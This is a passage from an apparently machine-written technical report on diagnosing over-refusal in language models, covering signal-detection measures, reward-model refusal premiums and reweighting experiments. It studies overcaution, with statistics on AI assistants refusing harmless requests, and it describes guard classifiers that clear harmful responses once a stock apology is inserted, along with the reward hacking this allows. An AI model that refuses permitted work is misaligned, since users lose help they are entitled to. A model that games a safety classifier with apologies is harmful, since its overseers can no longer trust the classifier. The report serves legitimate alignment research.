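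For the three proprietary models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost limited the analysis to between 28 and 30 XSTest requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth also compared all 13 models on a shared set of 28 requests, 20 harmless and 8 harmful. With so few requests, a single one can change d′ considerably. If a model answers all 20 harmless requests and refuses all 8 harmful ones under three wordings of a prompt, the raw formula gives an infinite d′, which the analysis reduces to about 4.45 with a standard correction. If the model instead answers one of the harmful requests under all three wordings, d′ falls to about 3.48. Gemini's reported 4.08 and Claude's 2.88 are therefore weak evidence that Gemini distinguishes harmful from harmless requests better. The finding that prompt family affects c more than d′ is better supported, since it held in both the shared set and the ten open-weight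 models.

Asking a model whether it would refuse can't replace this kind of test. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict their response to each of 300 requests, then sent them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Llama 3.1 405B had a c of −0.86, which describes its predictions, not its refusals. It often predicted a refusal and then answered. On requests it consistently answered, its predictions were right only 68.7 per cent of the time, so a developer who relied on them would have greatly overestimated its over-refusal.

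### Moving the criterion without improving discriminability

Accuracy can hide the difference between the two faults. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether models use a software tool only when they should. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64 on balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on cases that needed the tool and its accuracy on cases that did not. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. The two models therefore needed opposite corrections despite their similar scores.

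In that work, acting is the positive response, so a high c means reluctance to act. This corresponds to a low c in this report, where the positive response is refusal.

Dong and colleagues also tried to shift only the criterion. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether a tool would help in some physical situation, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. They used a fixed rule to calculate how much each tool would help, which gave them a known scale for estimating sensitivity (their term for discriminability) and criterion. They then added a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to make it more likely to approve an action, and trained an unmodified copy of the model to reproduce the altered answers.

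They did this with four models. All four became readier to act, though for Gemma 3 12B the shift fell just short of statistical significance. Accuracy on questions held back from training rose by one to five points. Sensitivity didn't change significantly in any of the models, but that doesn't prove it stayed the same. A further test limited any change to within ±0.12 in two models and was inconclusive in the other two. Even a change of 0.12 would be a third of Gemma's original sensitivity of 0.36.

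Training the same models on the correct answers raised accuracy much more, by 17 to 24 points, as sensitivity increased and the criterion moved close to the correct place. The improvement in sensitivity didn't carry over reliably to other benchmarks, but the criterion shift appeared in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark scored. The shift helped models that had been too reluctant to act and mostly hurt those that had been too ready to act, in one case by about ten points.

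If refusals behave in the same way, retraining could reduce over-refusal on every benchmark without making the assistant any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Reporting d′ before and after retraining would reveal this. However, approving the use of a humidifier is very different from refusing a dangerous request, so the two may not respond to training in the same way.

### If the curves have different widths

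The formulas for d′ and c assume that apparent danger varies equally among harmful and harmless requests. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the corresponding assumption for factual questions, using the probabilities that three language models assigned to their own answers. Plotting z(H) against z(FA) for different criteria gives a line with a slope of 1 if the two distributions are equally wide. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and between 0.52 and 0.63 for the two models with instruction training. This gives some reason to doubt the assumption for refusals, although the study didn't measure them.

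If the two curves have unequal widths, a change in criterion can look like a change in discriminability. Suppose Model B's slope is 0.6 instead of 1. When a change in criterion cuts its false refusals from 30 to 10 per cent, it refuses about 65 per cent of harmful requests, instead of the 53 per cent in the table. Its calculated d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.67, although the curves haven't moved. With a slope of 1.5, the model refuses only about 38 per cent of harmful requests, and its calculated d′ falls.

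Errors of this kind are well known in psychology. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* describes an observer who can detect a signal but whose d′ would be zero at a sufficiently lenient criterion. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026), in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two groups differed only in bias. A sound measure should find a false difference in sensitivity about 5 per cent of the time, but d′ and other common measures often exceeded that rate. They recommend an alternative that allows for the slope, m:

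dₐ = √[2 / (1 + m²)] × [z(H) − m·z(FA)]

For Model B with a slope of 0.6, dₐ is 1.40 both before and after the change in criterion.

In the experiment on system prompts, those that put answering first produced the highest c and a higher d′ than two of the other families. A slope below 1 could create that difference in d′ without any change in discriminability. The results for clarity don't fit that explanation, because the most detailed prompts had the lowest c and, if anything, a slightly higher d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth assumed equal widths and did not measure the slope.

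To estimate it, a developer needs H and FA at several criteria. The developer can record the probability of refusal for each request, then calculate both rates as if the model refused whenever that probability was above 10 per cent, above 20 per cent and so on. If the curves are equally wide, d′ will be about the same at every cut-off. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* applies this check to individual listeners. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, is a less reliable way to vary the criterion. Cacioli expected temperature to move only the criterion, but it also changed how well the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

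### If the test requests change

The proportion of harmful requests in a test doesn't affect H or FA, because the developer calculates one from the harmful requests and the other from the harmless ones. Changing which requests are in either group can change both d′ and c. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the same recent models refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of XSTest prompts but 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals.

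Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, 2 per cent of XSTest's harmless ones and 30 per cent of FalseReject's. With XSTest, d′ is 3.70 and c is 0.20, so the model appears to tell harmful requests from harmless ones well and to be slightly reluctant to refuse. With FalseReject, d′ falls to 2.17 and c to −0.56, so the same model appears worse at telling them apart and too ready to refuse. Neither c is the model's true criterion, so a developer should compare versions on the same requests and choose ones that resemble real traffic.

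A classifier that filters prompts can also distort both numbers. On a difficult part of OR-Bench, one blocked 17.4 per cent of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent, so a d′ calculated from the total would mostly describe the classifier.

### From d′ and c to a cause

A low c with a high d′ suggests a misweighted reward, since overweighting harm lowers the threshold without making requests harder to tell apart. But a misaligned proxy can do the same. Suppose the reward pays an extra amount, s, for any refusal, perhaps because labellers liked the apologetic wording. Refusing is now best when

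p > (b − s) / (b + k)

With b = 1 and k = 9, raising s from 0 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 10 to 5 per cent. Raising k from 9 to 19 with s = 0 also gives 5 per cent, so the two rewards favour refusing exactly the same requests. For any s below b, some value of k has the same effect. But if s is greater than b, the reward favours refusing even a request that has no chance of causing harm, which no finite value of k can do. Refusals of plainly harmless requests are therefore hard to explain by overweighting harm, unless the model has misjudged the risk.

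Dong and colleagues found a similar effect of wording in some models that seemed reluctant to approve actions. When they reversed the question so that "No" meant acting, most of the reluctance disappeared in four of the 16 models tested, because those four had mainly preferred the word "No". The other 12 remained reluctant under both wordings.

A model that overestimates the danger of every request by the same amount will also have a low c, even if its reward has the right weights. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, which analyzes monkeys choosing between options with unequal rewards, notes that moving the criterion one way has the same effect on choices as moving all the evidence the other way.

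Trigger words complicate matters further, because their effect on d′ and c depends on which test requests contain them. Take a model that refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and 10 per cent of harmless ones when none contains a trigger word. Now suppose a trigger word raises a request's apparent danger by one standard deviation:

| Requests containing a trigger word | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
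|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| All | 99% | 39% | 2.56 | −1.00 |
| Harmless only | 90% | 39% | 1.56 | −0.50 |
| Harmful only | 99% | 10% | 3.56 | −0.50 |

When a model refuses requests because they contain trigger words, the fault looks different depending on the test. In matched pairs such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", both requests contain the trigger word, so the refusal threshold seems too low. If the harmless requests contain trigger words and the harmful ones are politely worded requests for help with fraud, the model seems bad at telling them apart. If only the harmful requests contain trigger words, the fault makes the model seem better at telling them apart. A developer who suspects trigger words should therefore calculate discriminability (d′) and threshold (c) separately for requests with and without them.

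A low d′ has at least three possible explanations. Training may have rewarded refusals based on the wrong feature, or the model may have learned to rely on that feature even though the reward was correct. The model may also be unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, either because it understands too little or because the text doesn't show which kind a request is, as when an attacker and a defender ask the same question about a security flaw. We can't tell from a model's size whether ability is the problem. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's results, Llama 3.3 70B had a d′ of 2.29, while a Llama model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained further had a d′ of 0.98.

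To check whether limited ability is the cause, the developer can ask the model to label each request as harmful or harmless instead of responding to it. If the labels are accurate but the refusals are not, the model can tell the requests apart, and the fault more likely lies in what training taught it to refuse. The cause could still be either a misaligned proxy or misgeneralisation, since both can produce the same sensitivity (d′) and threshold (c). To distinguish them, the developer has to look at the scores that the reward model gives to answers and refusals.

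## Does the reward favour refusing harmless requests?

A developer can test this directly by giving the reward model one request with two responses, a refusal and a helpful answer. The difference between the two scores is the refusal premium:

Δ = r(x, refusal) − r(x, helpful answer)

A positive Δ on the Linux question means that the reward pushed the policy towards refusing it. If Δ is negative and the policy refuses anyway, something else caused the refusal, perhaps a wrong rule that the policy learned from a sound signal. The size of Δ also determines what share of labellers the Bradley–Terry model predicts would choose the refusal, which is 73 per cent when Δ is 1.

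### Varying harm and trigger words separately

One positive premium doesn't show why the reward favours a refusal. For that, the developer needs premiums for many requests in which harm and trigger words vary independently. Let h be the harm in answering, from 0 to 1, and let t be 1 if the request contains a trigger word and 0 otherwise. The developer then fits

Δ = a + bh + gt

Here a is the premium on a harmless request with no trigger word. The slope b is how much the premium rises from a harmless request to a fully harmful one, and g is how much a trigger word adds when the harm stays the same. If the reward depends only on the intended considerations, g should be close to zero.

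The straight line follows from the expected-value rule for refusing. If h is the probability of harm, a harmless answer is worth 1, a harmful answer is worth −4 and a refusal is worth 0, then the expected value of refusing minus that of answering is −(1 − h) + 4h, which is −1 + 5h.

The table gives a constructed example, in which the developer wants the assistant to refuse only when h is above 0.5.

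| Request | h | t | Misweighted reward: −1 + 5h | After reweighting: −2.5 + 5h | Misaligned proxy: −2 + h + 3t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a Python process | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Kill a Python process | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.5 | +1 (error) |
| Open a lock without its key | 0.3 | 0 | +0.5 (error) | −1 | −1.7 |
| Trick a relative out of her savings | 1 | 0 | +4 | +2.5 | −1 (error) |
| Kill a neighbour | 1 | 1 | +4 | +2.5 | +2 |

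The misweighted reward turns positive at h = 0.2, so it favours refusing the question about the lock. Changing a to −2.5 raises that threshold to 0.5, which corrects the error. A harmless answer is now worth 2.5 and a harmful one is worth −2.5.

The misaligned proxy favours refusing the harmless Python question and helping with the fraud. The value of a would have to be below −3 to correct the first error and above −1 to correct the second, so no value corrects both. Errors in both directions are therefore a sign of a misaligned proxy if they depend on the trigger word. A reward model that just estimates harm poorly will also make both kinds of error, but they won't depend on that word.

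A misaligned proxy can also produce errors in only one direction. With Δ = −2.5 + 5h + t, the reward favours refusal above h = 0.5 when a request has no trigger word and above h = 0.3 when it has one. The reward still favours refusing every request that the assistant should refuse, and the fault shows up only in the estimate of g.

To estimate g, the developer needs harmful and harmless requests both with and without trigger words. If the test contains only harmless requests without trigger words and harmful requests with them, it can't distinguish the misaligned proxy in the table from Δ = −2 + 4h, a sound reward with the intended threshold. Both give −2 on the harmless requests and +2 on the harmful ones.

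If the reward is higher for apologetic wording on every request, the fit includes the extra amount in a, where it looks like a low value placed on helpfulness. Length can affect a too, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer. To detect these effects, the developer has to keep the request fixed and vary the response, for example by comparing a stock apology with an equally firm refusal that gives reasons.

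### How reward models score refusals

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first large public test of this kind. Each item has a request, a better response and a worse one. A reward model passes an item if it gives the better response the higher score, so the benchmark records the sign of Δ but not its size. Of the 740 items in the safety section, 250 come from XSTest and have harmless requests that contain a trigger word. The better response to these is an answer. For the other 490 items, the better response is a refusal.

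That imbalance makes the overall safety score a poor guide to over-refusal. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher would get 66.2 per cent. Two of the 20 leading open models that Lambert and colleagues list scored 65.8 and 66.3 per cent, though the totals don't show whether this was because they favoured refusals. The model at the top of the list scored 92.2 per cent, or about 58 errors. If all of these were on the harmless XSTest requests, it would have favoured refusing 23 per cent of those requests. A developer should therefore look at the harmless subset separately. They still can't estimate g from that subset, because the XSTest requests contain trigger words whether they are harmful or not.

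RewardBench also covers models with no separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the policy on labellers' choices without that intermediate step, and the reward is implicit in how training changed each response's probability. Lambert and colleagues give the formula for this implicit reward. One of its terms depends only on the request, so it cancels when we subtract the score of the answer from the score of the refusal:

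Δ = β × {ln[π(refusal) / π₀(refusal)] − ln[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]}

Here π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model after it, and β is a constant that controls how close training keeps π to π₀. If training doubled the probability of the refusal and halved that of the answer, Δ is β ln 4. A positive Δ shows that preference training made the refusal more likely relative to the answer. But because this reward is computed from the model itself, it can't show whether the labels were wrong or the model learned the wrong rule from them.

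Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, came closer to varying harm and wording separately. They wrote 45 neutral-sounding queries and paired each with a benign and a malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for jokes to turn against a group of people. They also took 440 queries from CASE-Bench that sound harmful but are harmless in the right context. Five reward models, and GPT-4o as a judge, scored five kinds of response to each query: full compliance, a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer topic, and partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details.

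On the neutral-sounding queries, most of the reward models scored full and partial compliance highest when the motive was benign, and direct and explained refusals highest when it was malicious, so b was clearly positive. On the harmful-sounding queries, two of the models ranked full compliance first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. If an assistant trained on either of those two refused such queries, these scores wouldn't explain why. A regression on the scores from both sets of queries would give only a rough value of g for each model, because the sets differ in more than their wording. It would need the scores themselves, because the published rankings show which response each model scored higher, but not by how much.

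Zheng and colleagues also asked 480 people to rate responses on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 evaluations. The table shows the difference between each response's average rating and the rating for full compliance.

| Response | Helpfulness | Ethical appropriateness | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −2.36 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with explanation | −3.08 | −1.45 | +2.31 |
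| Redirection | −2.79 | −1.71 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −0.62 | +1.11 |

People disliked partial compliance much less than the other three. The reward models often ranked it lowest of the four, and several ranked direct refusal highest when the motive was malicious. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, but they also found that most models scored it near the top for neutral-sounding queries with benign motives. The undervaluing therefore probably depends on the kind of query.

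A conflict with users' preferences also doesn't prove that the reward is misaligned. The participants reacted well when the assistant complied with malicious requests too, which no developer wants to reward. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, and a developer who values honesty might reasonably want the reward model to score such a response below an open refusal. The ranking of direct refusals is more suspicious, because a direct refusal and an explained one withhold the same help. If a reward model consistently scores the one without reasons higher, avoiding harm is unlikely to be the explanation.

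### Refusal wording as evidence of safety

The clearest evidence that a model can score refusal wording instead of harm comes from guard models, the classifiers that developers use to filter harmful requests and responses. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) inserted a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." into responses known to be harmful. The harmful content stayed the same, so in the earlier notation q was fixed and only s changed.

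With that apology at the start, a guard called WildGuard changed its label from harmful to harmless on 37.7 per cent of the responses. It had labelled only 67.4 per cent of them harmful without the apology, so the apology reversed more than half of its correct labels. Three control sentences, including "The capital of France is Paris", together changed the label on only 0.7 per cent. More complete refusals had a larger effect. "I cannot" changed 4.6 per cent of the labels and "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4 per cent, while the fragment "fulfill your request" changed none.

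Feng and colleagues found a likely source in WildGuard's training data, which contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". In the data for GuardReasoner, another guard with the same weakness, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. A classifier can treat an apology as proof of safety and still label almost all such examples correctly. Two guards whose training data included a wider range of safe responses, such as redirections and explanations of possible harm, were hardly more sensitive to refusals than to the control sentences. This supports the explanation, but the guards also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the data was the cause.

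This fault matters for rewards because developers sometimes use a classifier's verdict as part of the score, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. If a guard with this fault supplied the harmlessness score, a policy could raise its reward by apologising and then giving the harmful instructions. The link to over-refusal is less direct, because a guard that classifies apologies as safe may also correctly classify an ordinary answer about Linux as safe, in which case an apology adds no reward. An apology adds reward only when the guard would otherwise rate the answer as less than certainly safe, which is most likely when the request or the answer contains a trigger word.

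### Looking for the preference in the data

The developer can also check whether refusals won too often in the comparisons used to train the reward model. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasion in Bai and colleagues' work were following instructions to judge only harm. A good answer to a harmless request can't be more harmless than a refusal, so any small doubt about it counts in favour of the refusal. Comparisons that judge only harm can therefore push Δ up or leave it at zero, and only comparisons about helpfulness can make it negative.

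*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) audits the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's public preference data, and its results seem at first to contradict that account. Refusals appeared in around 72 to 73 per cent of both the responses that labellers chose and those they rejected. Oprea and Bâra conclude that refusal alone doesn't introduce a strong bias.

But nearly equal rates are weak evidence here, partly because the data combine comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. If refusals won 70 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons in which only one response refused, and 30 per cent of an equal number of such helpfulness comparisons, the combined figure would be 50 per cent. The audit would show no preference, even though labellers strongly favoured refusals when judging harmlessness and strongly disfavoured them when judging helpfulness.

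The refusal rate is also implausibly high for data that include many ordinary requests for help. Oprea and Bâra may have counted refusals anywhere in the conversation, since the entries average about 950 characters, far longer than the final replies in their printed samples. Both versions of a conversation are identical up to the final reply, so an early refusal would count in both and hide any difference between the final replies. If only 4 per cent of pairs differed in whether they contained a refusal, a refusal rate one percentage point higher among the preferred versions would mean that the version with the refusal was preferred in 2.5 of every 4 such pairs, or 62.5 per cent.

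Oprea and Bâra also gave a reward model an explicit refusal indicator alongside the text. Its accuracy in predicting labellers' choices rose only from 72 to 74 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when they added a toxicity score instead. The small gain shows that the indicator added little information beyond the text, which already contained the refusals. The model may already have been relying heavily on refusal wording.

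A better audit would count only the pairs in which one final reply refuses and the other doesn't. It would count them separately by type of comparison, level of harm and whether trigger words are present. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) applied the first step to other features of style, using 2,500 comparisons from a data set used to train several popular reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, labellers chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent.

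They then tested what reward models had learned from such data. A language model rewrote a response to add one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it. The two rewrites form a matched pair, since both came from the same rewriter and differ mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features tested, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time. A strong preference for a feature is not a fault in itself. The models also preferred structured responses very often, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of those pairs.

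A small imbalance in the data can cause this. If jargon wins 54.4 per cent of comparisons and nothing else differs, the Bradley–Terry model assigns it a reward of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. Differences in quality will usually outweigh this in ordinary comparisons, but a matched pair has no such differences, so the response with jargon can win every time. A developer should therefore report the average difference in reward as well as how often one response wins.

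Refusal wasn't one of the five features, but the same arithmetic applies to it. Under the drift-penalty formula with λ = 0.05, even a refusal premium of 0.18 multiplies the odds of refusing by about 34. A model that began by refusing one harmless request in ten would end up refusing almost four in five. To test how the wording of a refusal affects the reward, a developer could use the rewriting method to turn an explained refusal into a stock apology and back again, then compare the scores.

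### Searching for conflicts between the policy and the reward

Matched pairs only test features that someone has thought to vary. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find suspicious rewards without choosing a feature first. The method looks for responses that have a high probability under the starting model but a low score from the reward model, or the reverse, and sends them to a human for review.

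For each request, the method samples several responses from the starting model. It records how many standard deviations each response's reward is from the average for that request, and does the same for the logarithm of its probability. The conflict score is the size of the gap between the two:

conflict = |standardised reward − standardised log-probability|

If an answer to the Linux question has a log-probability one standard deviation above average and a reward 1.5 standard deviations below average, its conflict score is 2.5. A second measure, based on Kendall's tau, compares how the two models rank all the sampled responses. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The method selects requests with low ranking agreement and a high average conflict score.

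Liu and colleagues describe four types of conflict. In two, the reward model corrects the starting model, either by rewarding a safe response that the starting model gave a low probability or by penalising a harmful one that it gave a high probability. In the third, the reward model gives a high score to a harmful response of a kind missing from its training data. The fourth matters most for over-refusal, because the reward model penalises a safe response, possibly because of spurious features. In their example, a user asks for ways to trick people into military service, and the reward model gives −3.69 to a response that advises informing recruits fully and getting their consent. The request was harmful, so this isn't over-refusal like the Linux case, but a reward model that penalises safe answers to alarming requests could well lead to refusals of harmless ones too.

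To test the method, they trained a starting model on seven categories of harm and a smaller reward model on eight, with one category in common. They then retrained the reward model on the conflicts the method had found and used it to train the policy. A separate model, trained on the full data set, graded the results on a scale where lower means safer. Training on the original reward gave a score of 3.92. Correcting the selected conflicts lowered it to −2.90, while correcting the same number of randomly chosen examples lowered it to −0.64, about two-thirds of the improvement. The grades measured only safety, so they can't show whether the policy became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

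The method would miss some of the most important cases of over-refusal, because Liu and colleagues assume that agreement between a strong starting model and the reward is generally trustworthy. The Llama 2 experiment in *Think Before Refusal* showed that supervised fine-tuning can produce over-refusal before any reward model is involved. If the starting model and the reward model both favour refusing the Linux question, the method finds no conflict. Response length can also distort the results, because log-probability is summed over a response's words and tends to fall as the response gets longer. This alone can make a short refusal look likely and a long answer unlikely, which could hide a reward model's preference for refusals or create a false conflict when it correctly prefers the answer. A developer using the method to study over-refusal should divide the log-probability by the length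 and include at least one refusal and one answer for every request.

### Who decides how harmful a request is?

All these tests need a judgment of harm from outside the reward model. Without one, the developer can measure Δ but can't tell whether it should be positive. An error in that judgment can also change the diagnosis. Suppose the true relationship is Δ = −2.5 + 5h + 1.5t, so that the reward model gives extra weight to trigger words. If the people rating harm also overreact to those words, and rate requests containing them 0.3 too high, the fitted value of g will be 1.5 − 5 × 0.3, which is zero. The developer will then miss the misaligned proxy because the raters made the same mistake as the reward model. If the raters instead overlook a real danger that tends to accompany certain trigger words, the fitted g will be positive even though the reward is sound.

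It is therefore risky to take ratings from the labellers who supplied the preference data, or from a model trained on their choices. Another language model may have different faults, but it may also apply a different standard. Liu and colleagues tried both their grading model and GPT-4o as substitutes for human reviewers. The grading model scored the policy trained on GPT-4o's judgments as safer than the one trained on its own (−3.53 against −2.90, where lower is safer). They suggest that GPT-4o applied a different safety preference. If it was simply stricter, the h it supplied would make a reward that favours many refusals look better than it should.

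What the raters see also matters. In Zheng and colleagues' study, participants knew the motive behind each request and rated how ethically appropriate the response was. The type of response explained 21.9 per cent of the variation in those ratings, while the motive explained 0.04 per cent. The participants were playing assigned roles, which may have weakened the effect of the motive. Still, the result suggests that people rating a response react mostly to how it treats the user. It also suggests that a developer who wants to know how harmful a request is should ask raters about the request before showing them any response.

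To keep trigger words from influencing the rating, the developer can have raters judge a version of the request without them, such as "stop a Python process", after checking that the meaning is the same. The raters should use the written specification instead of their own sense of danger, because the aim is to measure departures from the intended objective. Zheng and colleagues kept a query and its motive only if at least five of six annotators agreed with the intended label. This filter makes the reference more reliable but removes the borderline requests on which over-refusal is most common. If the specification leaves some borderline requests undecided, the developer can fit the equation twice, once with low values of h for those requests and once with high values. If g stays well above zero both times, that result doesn't depend on how the developer settles those cases.

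## What happens when the reward is reweighted, optimised harder or replaced?

Reward scores show whether the reward favours a refusal over an answer, but the policy may be refusing for some other reason. To find out whether the reward is responsible, a developer can change it and see whether the refusals change too. Before running the test, the developer should write down what each explanation predicts, because almost any change to safety training affects the refusal rate, and most explanations can account for a fall once it has been observed.

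### Changing the weights

If the reward is only misweighted, giving harm less weight should raise the refusal threshold and leave discriminability (d′) about the same. Over-refusal then falls and harmful compliance rises, so the model moves along a trade-off it already had. If apparent danger varies equally among harmful and harmless requests, the developer can calculate which targets are within reach. To keep over-refusal at or below FA and harmful compliance at or below M, the model needs

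d′ ≥ z(1 − M) − z(FA)

With both limits at 10 per cent, the minimum d′ is 2.56. Of the two invented models described earlier, Model A (d′ = 2.58) can just meet these limits, but Model B (d′ = 1.37) can't meet them at any weight.

A failed sweep of weights is evidence against simple misweighting, but it doesn't prove that the proxy is misaligned, because a low d′ can have other causes. A successful sweep doesn't prove misweighting either, because a fixed bonus for every refusal can shift the threshold exactly as extra weight on harm does.

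One way to change the weight is to change the mix of training requests. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of requests that the model should refuse to requests that it should answer, and saw a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. They also varied the strength of a safety score that they added to an ordinary helpfulness reward. An ideal response earned 1, a response with disallowed content earned −1, and flawed responses earned a third of a point either way. In a second version, they multiplied all these values by ten. The share of unsafe responses fell from 3.8 to 1.4 per cent, and over-refusal rose from 9.7 to 12.3 per cent, although the second change is within the margin of error. (The table of results seems to have two column headings reversed. These figures follow the reading that agrees with the text.)

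A third model, which learned from human safety comparisons, gave unsafe responses 0.7 per cent of the time and refused 24.7 per cent of harmless requests. By the formula above, moving along the second model's trade-off from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent unsafe responses would raise over-refusal from 12.3 to roughly 18 per cent, so the extra safety explains about half of the third model's extra over-refusal. The other half suggests that the two rewards differed in what they measured as well as in how heavily they weighted it.

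*Refuse without Refusal* has a clearer example of the same distinction, though it uses supervised examples rather than a reward. The experimenters trained Llama 3.1 8B on different numbers of safety examples. The responses to harmful requests contained only a refusal in one condition, only the reasons for refusing in another, and both in a third. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe questions that each model answered.

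| Safety examples | Statement only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

All nine models answered at most 3 per cent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Adding bare refusals had much the same effect as giving harm more weight. When the number of examples rose from 256 to 1,024, the criterion (c) fell from about −0.97 to −1.52, while d′ fell only from 1.83 to 1.62. With 1,024 examples that gave reasons instead, d′ was 2.43. *Refuse without Refusal* reports no number of bare refusals that came close to 71 per cent, so a developer who varied only the amount of safety data would have missed the better fix, which was to include reasons.

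Developers can also let training choose the weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked labellers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Labellers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One model learned to score helpfulness, R, and another learned to score cost, C, which is positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Training then maximises average R on the condition that average C + d is no greater than zero, where d is a margin set by the developer. In practice, it maximises

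average R − μ(average C + d)

Training raises μ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is below the limit. The weight on harmlessness, w in the earlier examples, equals μ / (1 + μ). A μ of 1 gives the two considerations equal weight, and a μ of 19 gives the weight of 0.95 that made the earlier reward favour refusing the Linux question.

This should help with a misweighted reward, because the weight on harm stops rising once the policy is safe enough. But the developer still has to choose d, and an overly strict margin brings the problem back. The method also relies on the cost model being accurate. Suppose a fifth of a set of harmless requests contain a trigger word, and the cost model wrongly gives answers to those requests a cost of +1 and every other response a cost of −1. A policy that answers everything has an average cost of −0.6.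 If d is 0.8, the limit is −0.8, and the constraint causes over-refusal because training will raise μ until the policy refuses at least half of the requests with trigger words.

Dai and colleagues started with a small open model, Alpaca-7B, and report that three rounds of training improved both its helpfulness and its harmlessness in human evaluations. Reweighting alone should improve one at the expense of the other, but the rounds also added new labels, new scoring models and, from the second round, prompts from deliberate attacks on the model. We therefore can't tell from the overall gain how much the adjustable weight contributed. Their comparison with a fixed weight, which did less well, is better evidence of that.

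Retraining a model at every reward weight takes a lot of compute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. A developer could use something similar to try many weights quickly, then retrain at one or two of them to check whether the results carry over.

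### Optimising harder

Optimising the reward harder should increase refusals if the reward is causing them. If the reward favours answering but the policy refuses anyway, harder optimisation should reduce refusals, at least on requests that come up in training.

Both kinds of reward fault should increase refusals, so the developer also needs a judge who is independent of the reward and scores helpfulness and harm separately. If the reward is misweighted, the judge should find that responses become less harmful as the reward's harmlessness score rises, but lose too much helpfulness. If the proxy is misaligned, the harmlessness score can rise while the judge finds no reduction in harm.

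The easiest way to optimise the reward harder is best-of-n selection, in which the developer samples n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This doesn't train the model, so any rise in refusals as n grows must come from the reward. Suppose the starting model refuses a harmless request one time in ten. If every refusal scores higher than every answer, the chance of selecting a refusal is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 34 per cent for n = 4 and 81 per cent for n = 16. If every answer scores higher, the chance is 0.1ⁿ, or 1 per cent for n = 2. Real scores overlap, so the changes will be more gradual. If the reward has separate scores for helpfulness and harm, the developer can also rerank the same samples at different weights to get a rough estimate of how reweighting affects refusals, with little extra compute.

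Best-of-n can select only from what the starting model already writes. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reinforcement learning usually moves the policy much further from that model, as measured by KL divergence. A fault that affects only unusual responses may therefore appear only during full training. To look for one, the developer can save copies of the policy (checkpoints) throughout training and plot over-refusal, the proxy reward and the independent judgments against each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model. Lambert cites 2023 work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on how this divergence relates to performance. In the typical pattern of over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines.

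In an early test of this kind, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* split the preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the policy. Lambert reports that after about 150,000 training samples, improvements on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other.

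This split can reveal errors specific to one reward model, but it is a poor test for over-refusal because both halves came from the same pool of comparisons. If crowdworkers favoured evasive replies throughout, both reward models would learn to score them highly, and both scores would rise as the assistant became more evasive. As with ratings of harm, the independent judgments need to come from outside that pool.

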